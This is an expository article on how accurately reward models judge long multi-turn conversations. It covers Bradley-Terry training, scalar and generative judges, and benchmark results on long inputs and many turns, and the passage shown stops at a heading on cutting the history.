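# How accurately reward models judge long multi-turn conversations

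## How a reward model reads a conversation

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI assistant's replies. Developers train it on judgments of which of two replies is better, then use its scores to train the assistant, a large language model, to give replies that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: teaching a language model to follow instructions, collecting preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the language model against the reward model. The language model being trained is called the policy.

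Many tests of reward models consist of one question and two candidate answers. Real conversations are longer, and the quality of a late reply can depend on something the user wrote much earlier. Suppose a user starts by mentioning a nut allergy and asking for replies under 80 words. After 18 more turns on other matters (a turn is one user message and the assistant's reply), the user asks for a dessert in turn 20. One candidate reply is a detailed recipe for almond cake. The other suggests lemon posset, which contains no nuts, and explains it in three sentences. The almond recipe looks more helpful on its own, but it is too long and dangerous for this user. Everything before the reply is the history. The allergy and the word limit are early constraints, which the user sets at the start and which still apply in turn 20.

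### Collecting preferences

Preference data begin with a choice between two replies. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model that offered two replies at every step. Workers picked the more helpful reply or, in separate conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Lambert notes that when people choose at every step, the conversation normally continues from the chosen reply, and developers can unroll it into training examples, one per turn. More often, developers collect a preference only on the last reply.

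For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered judgments on just over 40,000 prompts, many of them conversations already under way. Two different models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. Three to five annotators compared the two answers, judging only the last assistant reply and not the earlier ones. They used a six-point scale that ran from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better", and wrote a sentence or two to justify their rating. The team kept the three annotations that agreed best and discarded the sample if those three differed by more than two points.

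The result is a preference pair, made up of a chosen reply and a rejected one that usually share a conversation history. "Chosen" means only that the reply was judged better than the other. Both replies may be wrong, as Lambert points out, and the pair still goes into training. If both candidates in turn 20 had contained almonds, an annotator would still have marked one as better.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

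To turn choices into scores, most developers use a model of contests that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Write each strength as e^r, with r free to take any value, and the probability becomes σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a history h, a chosen reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, training minimises

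loss = −log σ( r(h, y⁺) − r(h, y⁻) )

averaged over all pairs. If the two replies get equal scores, the loss is log 2, about 0.693, as *OR Else* (2026) notes in describing its own reward model. A lead of two points for the chosen reply implies an 88% chance that a rater prefers it, and the loss falls to 0.13. With the same gap in the wrong direction the loss is 2.13. The size of each correction depends on the factor 1 − σ(Δ), where Δ is the chosen reply's lead; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the effect as an implicit concentration on hard examples. At a lead of two points the factor is 0.12, at a deficit of two points 0.88, so pairs that the model already ranks with confidence teach it very little more.

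Because the loss contains only the difference between two replies' scores, the scale has no fixed zero. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a score of −14.5, which can be interpreted only by comparison with the scores of other replies to the same prompt. In a long conversation, a lower raw score at turn 20 than at turn 3 therefore doesn't show that quality has fallen, because the two replies follow different histories. Only rankings of replies to the same history are informative.

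Developers still use this recipe. For the *Nemotron-Cascade* family of reasoning models, they trained a scalar reward model (one that outputs a single number) from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on human preference pairs with this same objective. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that one pass over the data worked best.

### One sequence, one number

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), so a chat template first converts the conversation into that form. The template puts a special marker with the speaker's role (system, user or assistant) before each message and another marker after it, then joins the messages in order. The dessert conversation becomes a sequence that runs from the user's first message, which includes the sentence about nuts, through eighteen more exchanges to the request for a dessert and one of the two candidate replies. The reward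 model processes one sequence per candidate, and the two sequences are identical up to the start of the last reply.

At every token the network computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers: 2,048 of them in the small Llama model behind *OR Else*. Each position can draw on the tokens before it and on none that come after. Only the end of the sequence therefore has access to the full history and the full reply, and that is where the model reads off its score. It multiplies the final hidden state z by a learned list of weights w and adds a constant:

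r(h, y) = w · z + b

*CRISP* (2026), a recent reward model for cultural propriety, has this form and takes the score at the last token that is not padding (filler added to make the sequences in a batch equal in length). Some developers replace the single set of weights with a small network but still take the score at the same token.

Training a reward model only on its output at the last token leaves its outputs at other positions almost meaningless. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) trained ordinary Bradley-Terry models from seven base models and tested them on a held-out tenth of the data. At the last token, they ranked the better reply first in 84% to 94% of pairs. Halfway through the replies, they did so in only 48% to 60%, and five of the seven were within about two points of chance. Adding loss terms that push each intermediate output towards the final score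 raised the halfway figure to as much as 88.9%, with little change at the end. The information was therefore available halfway through, but the standard loss doesn't train the model to use it there. Likewise, in the dessert conversation, the model doesn't build up a score from turn to turn. The allergy affects the score only if the network's layers carry it into the last token's hidden state.

### How the score reaches the policy

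In reinforcement learning the policy writes a reply to a history from the training set and the reward model, now frozen, scores it. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) stresses how cheap this step is: one pass over the finished sequence, where the policy needed a pass for every token it wrote. An update then makes replies with above-average scores more probable and the rest less so. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before this stage, which gives

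reward = r(h, y) − β · log( π(y | h) / π₀(y | h) )

where π is the policy, π₀ the frozen earlier copy and β the strength of the penalty. If the almond cake outscores the posset, the policy will write more almond cake.

Best-of-N selection uses the scores without training the assistant. The assistant generates N candidate replies, the reward model scores each, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Fine-tuning the assistant on the winning replies is a separate method called rejection sampling. In a conversation, the choice of reply also affects later turns. In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated two, four or eight candidates at each of three turns and continued the conversation from the winner, so a bad pick in one turn became part of the history for the next.

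### Scalar models, generative models and LLM judges

A generative reward model is a language model trained to read instructions, the conversation and usually both replies, reason about them in text, and end with a verdict such as "A". Reinforcement learning needs a number, and *Reward Auditor* (2025) gives a common conversion, which uses the log-probability the model assigns to the verdict token as the score. An LLM judge also writes out a verdict, but it is a general-purpose model given a prompt, with no special training for the task. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the main variants, which are comparing two answers, grading one answer alone, and grading with a reference solution. Lambert treats generative reward models and LLM judges under one heading, but they are worth separating because a prompted judge's failure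 is no evidence about a model trained to judge.

| | Input | Output | Cost of a judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | History and one reply | One number | One pass over the input |
| Generative reward model | Instructions, history, usually both replies | Written reasoning and a verdict | That pass, plus often hundreds of written tokens |
| LLM judge | The same, with all guidance in the prompt | A verdict or grade, often with an explanation | Similar, and higher if the judge is a very large model |

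Estimates of how much more computation generative reward models need than scalar ones vary widely. In the *RLBFF* experiments, Wang and colleagues put scalar models at under 0.1 seconds per task and generative ones at over 10 seconds. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists one comparison with only a fivefold difference in time and another with one output token against about 900. Most of the variation probably comes from how much the judge writes. In *Judging in Latent Space* (2026), a generative judge that produced about nine times fewer tokens ran six to nine times faster. Both kinds of model must process the whole history, so a longer conversation adds computation for both and should shrink the ratio between them.

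Generative models no longer trail in general on reward-model benchmarks, although Lambert describes them as tending to. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models on RM-Bench, a test of sensitivity to subtle errors, and found scalar models ahead on easy cases and generative ones ahead on hard cases. The paper's own written-reasoning model scored 88.2 on RM-Bench after training on 20,000 examples. A scalar model on the same 8-billion-parameter base scored 82.6, despite training on some 20 million annotations. The scalar model led on the older and easier RewardBench, 93.7 to 91.9. Wang and colleagues also built PrincipleBench, which covers aspects other than correctness, such as clarity, repetition and missed requirements, and includes up to ten earlier turns as context. On that benchmark, every scalar model beat every generative one. None of these averages separates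 short conversation histories from long ones.

### Three kinds of length

"Long conversation" can mean one with many tokens in its history, one with many turns or, loosely, one that ends in a long reply. These vary independently, so a history can be huge after one turn if the user pastes in a contract, or small after twenty quick questions. Wang and colleagues report that prompts in the multilingual part of the HelpSteer3 dataset average 4.0 turns and 2,110 characters, while those in the coding part average fewer turns (3.7) but more text (3,343 characters). Across the whole dataset, the averages are 3.5 turns and 2,638 characters of context, plus 1,695 characters per reply.

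Each kind of length can cause a different problem. The token count determines whether the input fits. *CRISP* has a maximum of 2,048 tokens, Li and colleagues dropped conversations above the same limit from their training data, and *OR Else* cut everything at 512. More turns mean more places where a constraint can appear, change or lapse. Reply length is a property of the candidate rather than the history, but it also affects scores, and Wang and colleagues list it among the features that reward models credit without good reason. An experiment that increases all three together cannot show which one caused the problem.

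### Pairwise accuracy and chance

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the chosen reply above the rejected one, by any margin. Random guessing yields 50%, so a model at 60% is only a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score.

The chance baseline depends on the test. A judge that sees both replies at once may favour whichever comes first, so several benchmarks count a pair as correct only if the judge gets it right in both orders. Guessing independently in each order then scores 25% on average, and always picking the first reply scores zero. Wang and colleagues found that one generative model was right on 77.1% of pairs with the chosen reply first, 65.1% with it second, and 62.6% in both orders. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives chance levels of 16.7% for fully ranking three replies and 4.2% for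 four. Generative models can also score below chance if they fail to write a usable verdict.

Disagreement between human labellers also limits how accurately a reward model can match their labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers. These are early figures, and heavily filtered datasets allow higher accuracy, but a score near 100% against raw human labels would be suspicious.

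### What the dessert pair requires

A reward model can rank the posset above the almond cake for the right reason only if its input includes turn 1. At 20 words per question and 80 per answer, nineteen finished turns come to 1,900 words, or roughly 2,500 English tokens, which already exceeds a 2,048-token limit.

Once the text is in place, the network has to connect "almond" in the reply with "nut allergy" nineteen turns earlier, although the dessert request doesn't mention allergies. To check the word limit, it has to roughly estimate the reply's length and compare it with the number in the first message. Both violations then have to outweigh the almond recipe's detail, completeness and length, which would earn it a high score in most other conversations.

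Ranking this one pair correctly does not show that any of this happened. A model that always scores short replies higher would also rank the posset first, as would one that responded to the word limit but not the allergy. Changing the history is a better test. Without turn 1, most raters would probably prefer the full recipe, and a reward model that uses the history should reverse its ranking too.

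## What happens to accuracy as the conversation gets longer

Two benchmarks from 2025 report different effects of length, but they lengthen the input in different ways. *LongRM* (Tang et al., October 2025), which introduced Long-RewardBench, reported that strong judges fall below 50% accuracy on a two-way choice once the input passes about 4,000 tokens. Long-RewardBench adds tokens mostly within a single turn, and its length curves come from models that write out a verdict. *AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil et al., May 2025) adds turns while the text stays fairly short. It found that scalar reward models do almost equally well on conversations with at least four user messages and on those with at least seven.

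### How Long-RewardBench builds its items

Each item has a long context, a question about it and two to four candidate replies. Tang and colleagues took contexts, questions and reference answers from public long-context datasets such as LongBench and InfiniteBench, then had a range of language models write the replies. An automatic metric scored each reply against the reference answer, and the scores decided which reply was "chosen", without any human comparison. For summaries the metric was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary in the same order. A good summary in different words can score lower than a worse one, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

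The benchmark has 1,000 preference pairs and 900 items that ask for a ranking. In half of the pairs, two different models wrote the replies. In the other half, one model wrote both, but the team damaged its input for one of them, for example by inserting 4,000 to 8,000 tokens of distracting text or cutting 4,000 to 32,000 tokens of context. For some questions, they removed the document that contained the clue. The rejected reply, like the almond cake recipe, therefore tends to miss something in the full context. The differences are large, with the chosen reply's metric score typically 40% to 80% higher.

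The inputs, however, are mostly documents rather than dialogues. Of the 1,900 items, 522 are question answering, 429 summarisation and 390 answering with citations. The rest cover code, safety, maths and learning from a list of worked examples. A typical input is one very long user message, so the benchmark measures the effect of more tokens but provides almost no evidence about the effect of more turns.

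### The drop at 4,000 tokens

The 4,000-token figure comes from a preliminary experiment on questions about a single document and synthetic reasoning problems. Tang and colleagues sampled 150 pairs in each of seven length bands, up to 128,000 tokens. They tested two general-purpose models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B, and two models trained specifically as judges, Skywork-Critic-70B and Selene-Mini-8B. Below 1,000 tokens, most did well, and Skywork-Critic was right on nearly all of the document questions. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below 50%. None recovered consistently in the longer bands, and at 128,000 tokens Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning problems.

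Results on the full set of pairs are less uniform. The table shows pairwise accuracy (%) by length, before the team did any training of its own.

| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 57.9 | 49.0 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Selene-Mini-8B | 58.0 | 58.0 | 51.0 | 56.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
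| Skywork-Critic-8B | 59.5 | 58.1 | 60.5 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.5 | 50.3 | 48.6 | 37.2 | 38.8 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9 | 59.7 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Nemotron-70B | 62.4 | 53.9 | 43.2 | 38.0 | 32.8 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 | 48.2 | 34.9 | 23.4 | 44.8 | 25.2 |
| Hermes-3-70B | 61.4 | 42.4 | 30.1 | 20.4 | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| Con-J-7B | 65.4 | 55.0 | 27.4 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
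| OffsetBias-8B | 41.4 | 14.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 44.0 | 13.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 4,000 tokens, nine of the twelve models score above 50%. Llama-3.3-70B scores 74.9%, although it scored below 50% at the same length in the preliminary experiment. As conversations get longer, eight models end well below where they started, though one of them, Skywork-Critic-8B, doesn't drop until the last band. Selene-Mini-8B stays level, Llama-3.1-8B dips but returns to where it started, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B rise to 81%.

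When a judge scores higher at 128,000 tokens than at 4,000, a change in the tasks is a likelier explanation than longer conversations being easier to judge. Across the whole benchmark, safety and summarisation make up 60% of the items in the 4,000-token band. The 128,000-token band has no safety items, and 45% of its items are questions about a single document. Each row of the table therefore compares different tasks as well as different lengths, and either could cause a rise or a moderate fall.

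### Scores too low to be guesses

Tang and colleagues describe the judges past 4,000 tokens as "no better than random choosing", which fits some of the scores but not those at 0%. With 150 pairs, guessing scores between about 42% and 58% in 95% of cases, so a judge at 45% could well be guessing. A judge at 0% could not be, because guessing would get about 75 pairs right. Even a judge that reads nothing and always picks the first reply would be right about half the time if the order is mixed.

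Scores far below 50% on a two-way choice have two possible sources. Either the judge systematically prefers the worse reply, or it often produces no verdict that the scoring program can read. The second is much more plausible here. If a share u of the outputs is usable and a share c of those is correct, then

measured accuracy = u × c

Con-J's 16.8% accuracy at 32,000 tokens could mean that it gave usable verdicts on about a third of the items and got half of those right by guessing, or that it gave usable verdicts on about a fifth and got 80% of those right. If usable verdicts are at least as accurate as guesses, their share of all outputs can be at most twice the measured accuracy, so at least 66% of Con-J's outputs at that length were unusable, apart from sampling error. The same calculation gives minimums of 15% at 8,000 tokens, 59% at 32,000 and 81% at 128,000 for Hermes-3-70B, and 46%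 at 128,000 for Nemotron-70B.

OffsetBias-8B and Gemma-2-27B score exactly zero in every band from 16,000 tokens upwards, presumably because the inputs did not fit. Their underlying models, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, came with context windows of 8,192 tokens. The two judges score 81.5% and 80.9% on RewardBench, a benchmark of short inputs, so they can follow the output format when the text is short. Con-J has a 32,000-token window but already drops to 27.4% at 16,000 tokens, which overflow doesn't explain.

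Tang and colleagues read the outputs and found that some judges did not follow the required format, while others gave an explanation favouring one reply and a verdict naming the other. They give examples of both failures but no rates. They also attribute the below-chance averages to "severe format misalignment", which fits the numbers better than their comparison with random choice. Con-J's accuracy at 128,000 tokens also suggests a format problem, since it rose from 0.8% to 63.5% after fine-tuning that taught both the output format and long-context judging.

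The results by task show the same pattern. In the table below, the columns from questions to maths, rounded to whole percentages, cover tasks where the model picks one of two replies. The last columns before the average cover tasks where it ranks two, three or four replies.

| Model | Type | Questions | Summaries | Safety | Worked examples | Citations | Code | Maths | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Average |
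|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50.0 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 37.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | Scalar | 65 | 81 | 59 | 81 | 69 | 72 | 83 | 41.0 | 20.3 | 16.2 | 50.1 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Scalar | 55 | 48 | 64 | 51 | 60 | 62 | 68 | 55.7 | 33.6 | 24.7 | 47.6 |
| Selene-Mini-8B | Generative | 50 | 58 | 50 | 68 | 56 | 54 | 70 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 32.8 |
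| Skywork-Critic-8B | Generative | 59 | 51 | 60 | 49 | 58 | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 29.6 |
| Con-J-7B | Generative | 46 | 43 | 33 | 34 | 30 | 56 | 32 | 20.7 | 16.1 | 9.7 | 27.5 |
| OffsetBias-8B | Generative | 3 | 20 | 28 | 12 | 18 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | LLM judge | 56 | 62 | 74 | 60 | 78 | 51 | 71 | 27.3 | 18.9 | 11.2 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 65 | 58 | 38 | 84 | 50 | 37 | 80 | 39.1 | 14.4 | 8.6 | 40.9 |
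| Llama-3.3-70B | LLM judge | 57 | 54 | 66 | 33 | 56 | 54 | 68 | 29.7 | 18.3 | 11.6 | 37.8 |
| Nemotron-70B | LLM judge | 47 | 33 | 57 | 41 | 54 | 53 | 65 | 25.7 | 22.3 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | LLM judge | 38 | 45 | 25 | 44 | 48 | 46 | 47 | 27.3 | 19.4 | 13.4 | 31.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LLM judge | 43 | 48 | 48 | 43 | 63 | 44 | 47 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 3.4 | 27.0 |
| Hermes-3-70B | LLM judge | 36 | 43 | 26 | 31 | 42 | 51 | 36 | 18.7 | 11.9 | 8.8 | 25.3 |
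| Gemma-2-27B | LLM judge | 15 | 5 | 23 | 28 | 2 | 18 | 25 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 9.9 |

The 37.5% baseline is the average score from random guessing across 1,300 two-way choices, 300 rankings of three replies and 300 rankings of four. Nine of the fourteen models score below it, but that doesn't necessarily reflect bad judgment. Skywork-Critic-8B, for example, picks the better of two replies in 49% to 60% of cases, depending on the task, but scores 0% on 300 items where the prompt asks for the same decision as a ranking. This is probably because its training as a critic taught it to name a winner, not to write out a ranking.

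The baseline is also uncertain. The printed chance levels of 16.7% and 4.2% apply if a ranking counts only when the whole order is right. But the scoring rule in the paper's appendix gives partial credit for each reply in its correct position, and under that rule a random order earns 33.3% with three replies and 25% with four. The overall baseline would then be 43.4%, and only the two scalar models would beat it. GRM-Llama3-8B's ranking scores of 33.6% and 24.7% are almost the same as guessing would earn with partial credit. The two-way columns are safer to read because they avoid this ambiguity.

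Scalar reward models give the cleanest evidence here because they always return a number, so they can't fail by answering in the wrong format. Weighted by the number of items, GRM-Llama3-8B ranks 56% of the pairs correctly and Skywork-Reward-V2-8B 72%. The first result is weak and the second respectable, but neither looks like a collapse. However, Tang and colleagues break down results by length only for generative models and LLM judges, so the well-known curve doesn't cover scalar models, which most of the previous section was about.

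Format failures are easier to catch than judgment failures, because a developer notices a missing verdict at once, while a readable but wrong verdict goes into training unnoticed. When verdicts are missing, the developer can retry, change the prompt or use a model with a larger context window.

### The same test on 2026 models

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) reran 243 Long-RewardBench items on newer systems. It compares LLM judges with decision models, which return a choice without writing any reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 stayed at about 81% accuracy at every length up to 64,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, where the earlier judges had supposedly become random, every LLM judge in the comparison scored between roughly 74% and 85%. The drop in accuracy at 4,000 tokens is therefore not a general property of LLM judges.

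Smaller models still lose accuracy as conversations get longer. Kev-4B, a decision model with 4 billion parameters, matched the LLM judges at 4,000 tokens with 78.0% accuracy, but fell by about 20 points at 8,000. At 64,000 tokens it judged four of nine items correctly (44.4%), which is too small a sample for a reliable estimate.

The paper also separates refusals from errors, which the original study did not. Two decision models with 32,000-token windows, d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1, scored 45.5% to 45.9% overall, which would look near random under the original study's approach. But on the items they answered, they were right 73.8% and 70.4% of the time. Clef-flash did badly even on the items it answered. It rejected 72 of the 243 items as too long and got only 43.9% of the rest right. With the rejected items counted as errors, its overall score would be about 31%.

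None of these systems is a scalar reward model. The scalar models on Long-RewardBench are built on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and those in AMULET come from the same period. The results below on scalar models and conversation turns therefore describe that generation, not the models of late 2026.

### Real conversations with more turns

Ramnath and colleagues drew AMULET's preference pairs, which differ only in the last reply, from three public datasets: the helpfulness conversations that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic (HH), WildFeedback and Nectar. They kept only conversations with at least four user messages, which left 460 pairs from the HH test split (HH-Test), 8,210 from the training split (HH-Train), 4,684 from WildFeedback and 6,531 from Nectar. They also reported results for conversations with at least seven user messages, of which HH-Train had 548, WildFeedback 1,867 and Nectar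 335. HH-Test had too few conversations of that length.

The three reward models are all scalar and came from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. Each cell in the table gives accuracy first for conversations with four or more user messages, then for those with seven or more.

| Model | HH-Test | HH-Train | WildFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM (70B) | 68.7 | 67.4 / 66.1 | 84.1 / 84.3 | 77.7 / 77.6 |
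| QRM (27B) | 63.3 | 64.8 / 63.3 | 72.3 / 72.6 | 75.0 / 74.9 |
| Skywork-Reward (8B) | 66.3 | 65.8 / 65.7 | 78.7 / 78.8 | 72.1 / 70.7 |
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 55.7 | 57.6 / 53.3 | 75.1 / 75.0 | 75.8 / 79.7 |
| GPT-4o, with explanation | 55.9 | 57.8 / 55.3 | 75.0 / 74.5 | 75.9 / 81.8 |

The two figures in each cell overlap, because conversations with seven or more user messages are also counted among those with four or more. This could hide a difference between shorter and longer conversations. With the overlap removed, INF-ORM's accuracy on WildFeedback is 84.0% for four to six messages and 84.3% for seven or more. On HH-Train, its accuracy falls from 67.5% to 66.1%. The largest drop for any reward model on any dataset is QRM's on HH-Train, from 64.9% to 63.3%. The longer group has 548 conversations, so a difference of that size is well within sampling error.

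Accuracy stayed level as conversations got longer, even though the test, if anything, slightly understated it for the longer ones. Some of these conversations exhausted the memory of the graphics processors that ran the reward models, and Ramnath and colleagues counted these cases as errors.

The table's scores for GPT-4o and the reward models also can't be compared directly, because GPT-4o had to be right in both presentation orders and the reward models only once. Most of GPT-4o's apparent deficit of about ten points on HH comes from this stricter rule. For one of its own GPT-4o prompts, in which the model labels each message's function before judging, the team published how often the two orders gave conflicting verdicts. On HH-Test, this prompt was right in both orders for 59.8% of pairs and in only one order for another 15.9%. Its average accuracy in a single order was therefore 67.8%,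 close to INF-ORM's 68.7%.

The level scores give only limited reassurance, because the shortest conversations in AMULET already have four user messages. Without a single-turn baseline, AMULET can't detect a fall in accuracy between the first message and the fourth. The conversations are also short in tokens. From WildFeedback, AMULET includes only those in which every message has fewer than 300 words.

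A more serious problem is that these pairs may not require the history at all. In the AMULET conversations, users changed what they were doing from one message to the next about 73% of the time, for example from asking a question to giving feedback. Earlier messages can still matter after such a shift, but the last request may often be enough to tell which reply is better. If so, a reward model given only the last request and the reply would also score about the same at four messages and at seven, so level accuracy doesn't show whether a model uses the history well or ignores it.

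*AttuneBench* (2026), a smaller test of emotional intelligence in language models, gives mixed evidence. It tested eleven general-purpose models, not reward models, and compared 162 conversations of five or six turns with 38 of seven to eleven. No model showed a significant difference in pairwise accuracy or overall score. But with only 38 longer conversations, the margin of error on one model's accuracy is around 15 points, so a substantial decline could go unnoticed. Another accuracy measure did fall significantly over the course of a conversation.

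### A two-turn test with a random baseline

One benchmark did report multi-turn results at chance level. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, asked how good the replies are that a reward model ranks near the top. Their measure, RETA, takes the best-scoring fraction η of a large set of replies and compares its quality with the average:

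RETA(η) = average quality of the top fraction η / average quality of all replies

Random selection would give a value of 1. On the first benchmark, with 100 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, the best reward model reached 1.063 for the top quarter. GPT-4 supplied the quality scores, and selecting directly by those scores would have given 1.184, so the reward model captured about a third of the possible improvement over random selection.

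For the multi-turn version, the team chose 20 of the 80 two-question sets in MT-Bench. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered each set 256 times, and GPT-4 graded the answers with moderate emphasis on the second answer. Several of the ten reward models did no better than random selection, and some did worse. Averaging three reward models had worked well on the first benchmark but did not help here.

Chen and colleagues show that weak reward models can be useless on two-turn tasks, but their comparison doesn't show that the number of turns is the reason. The MT-Bench questions include reasoning and maths, which are hard for small reward models in any format. The helpfulness prompts are not a single-turn control, because many of them already contain several rounds of dialogue. Twenty prompts is also a very small sample, and all ten models have at most 7 billion parameters per network, with several derived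 from Llama 2.

### The same content in more turns

To isolate the effect of the number of turns, an experiment has to keep the content fixed and change only how it is divided. In *MARS-Bench*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this with models that answer questions, not with reward models. They presented the same play-by-play records of basketball and ice hockey games in 1, 10 or 20 turns, then asked for statistics about a whole quarter, such as a player's shots and points. Another language model graded the answers against a checklist.

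Of the 19 models with published figures, 18 were less accurate with 20 turns than with one. The median loss was about nine points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 67.4% to 48.7%, OpenAI's o1 from 75.9% to 61.3%, and o3-mini at its high reasoning setting from 86.0% to 31.4%. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, from 89.8% to 93.8%.

For most models, the markers that separate messages in the chat template seem to account for little of the loss on their own. When Yang and colleagues compared a 20-turn dialogue with the same records joined into one block of text, the median difference across the 19 models was under two points, although o1 lost 18. They also found, in an attention analysis of a small Qwen model, that the markers absorb a noticeable share of the model's attention, so they could cause part of the loss. Having the relevant facts scattered among other exchanges probably matters more.

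More turns can also improve accuracy. In a separate test, the models had to report the current score after every batch of events. Smaller batches made this easier, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 5.0% with one batch to 76.6% with twenty. More turns lower accuracy when an answer depends on facts from many different turns, as it does when a judge has to check a late reply against early constraints.

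Newer answering models still have this problem. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested 100-turn dialogues in which the model must track a changing state and give an exact answer at every turn. With the full history in the input, accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns. It did not collapse when a verified summary of the current state replaced the history. The paper adjusted the difficulty to each model, so the collapse indicates how errors develop, not how often they would occur in ordinary use.

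This evidence applies only indirectly to reward models, because a reward model just has to recognise the better of two finished replies, while answering models have to produce the statistic themselves with their own earlier mistakes still in the history. But most reward models start from the same kind of network as answering models, and if that network has trouble finding a fact in turn 3, training it to output a score will not necessarily fix this.

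### Many tokens and many turns at once

*MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general-purpose models as judges on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Of its 2,400 items, 800 are dialogues, some with hundreds of turns. An assistant reads the dialogue in pieces, keeps running notes and answers a question at the end. The judge receives the original dialogue and two sets of notes with their answers, and has to pick the better set. To produce the worse set, the team made the assistant skip some of the updates to its notes.

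All 13 judges did worse on dialogues than on the benchmark's other tasks, which involve documents and long generated texts. Claude Opus 4.5 led with 68.3%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 67.1%. Llama-3.3-70B reached 51.0%, and Qwen2.5-72B only 37.5%. The benchmark counts unreadable verdicts as errors, so scores like Qwen2.5-72B's again combine unreadable answers with wrong ones. Most models stayed above 50% up to 64,000 tokens, but beyond 32,000 many changed their verdict when the two candidates swapped places.

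These are LLM judges, and they judged notes more than replies. Still, the results suggest that good performance on long documents may not carry over to long dialogues. Long replies are a separate difficulty, and *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models lag on those too.

Many generative reward models and LLM judges from 2024 and 2025 become much less accurate as the token count rises, and a large part of the loss comes from missing verdicts. At least one newer judge shows no loss up to 64,000 tokens. Three scalar reward models are about as accurate on conversations with four to six user messages as on those with seven or more. The evidence doesn't cover how scalar models' accuracy changes as the token count rises, or how accuracy changes between one turn and four.

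Neither Long-RewardBench nor AMULET directly tests conversations like the dessert example from the previous section. That conversation has 20 turns but only about 2,500 tokens, which is shorter than the length at which judges had trouble on Long-RewardBench. AMULET may include conversations with as many turns, but it groups together all conversations with seven or more user messages, and choosing the better response in its pairs doesn't necessarily depend on the first message. A direct test would keep the allergy and the two recipes fixed and change only what comes between them, using a single long message in one version and many short exchanges in the other.

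## What is lost when the history is cut or summarized

A conversation can exceed a reward model's input limit even when it is short by Long-RewardBench's standards. Suppose each turn of the dessert conversation takes 180 tokens, 75 for the user's message and 105 (about 80 words) for the reply. Twenty turns then take 3,600 tokens, and a reward model with a 2,048-token limit can process little more than half of them. The table shows what remains of the input for the lemon posset when the conversation is shortened in different ways.

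| Method | Tokens in the input | Allergy and word limit | Earlier assistant replies | Candidate reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,600 | Present | All 19 | Whole |
| Left truncation | 2,048 | Missing | Turns 10–19 and part of turn 9 | Whole |
| Right truncation | 2,048 | Present | Turns 1–11 | Missing |
| Last five turns | 900 | Missing | Turns 16–19 | Whole |
| First turn and last ten | 1,980 | Present | Turn 1 and turns 11–19 | Whole |
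| User messages only | 1,605 | Present | None | Whole |
| Each earlier reply summarized in 20 tokens | 1,985 | Present | 19 one-sentence summaries | Whole |

### Cutting from the start

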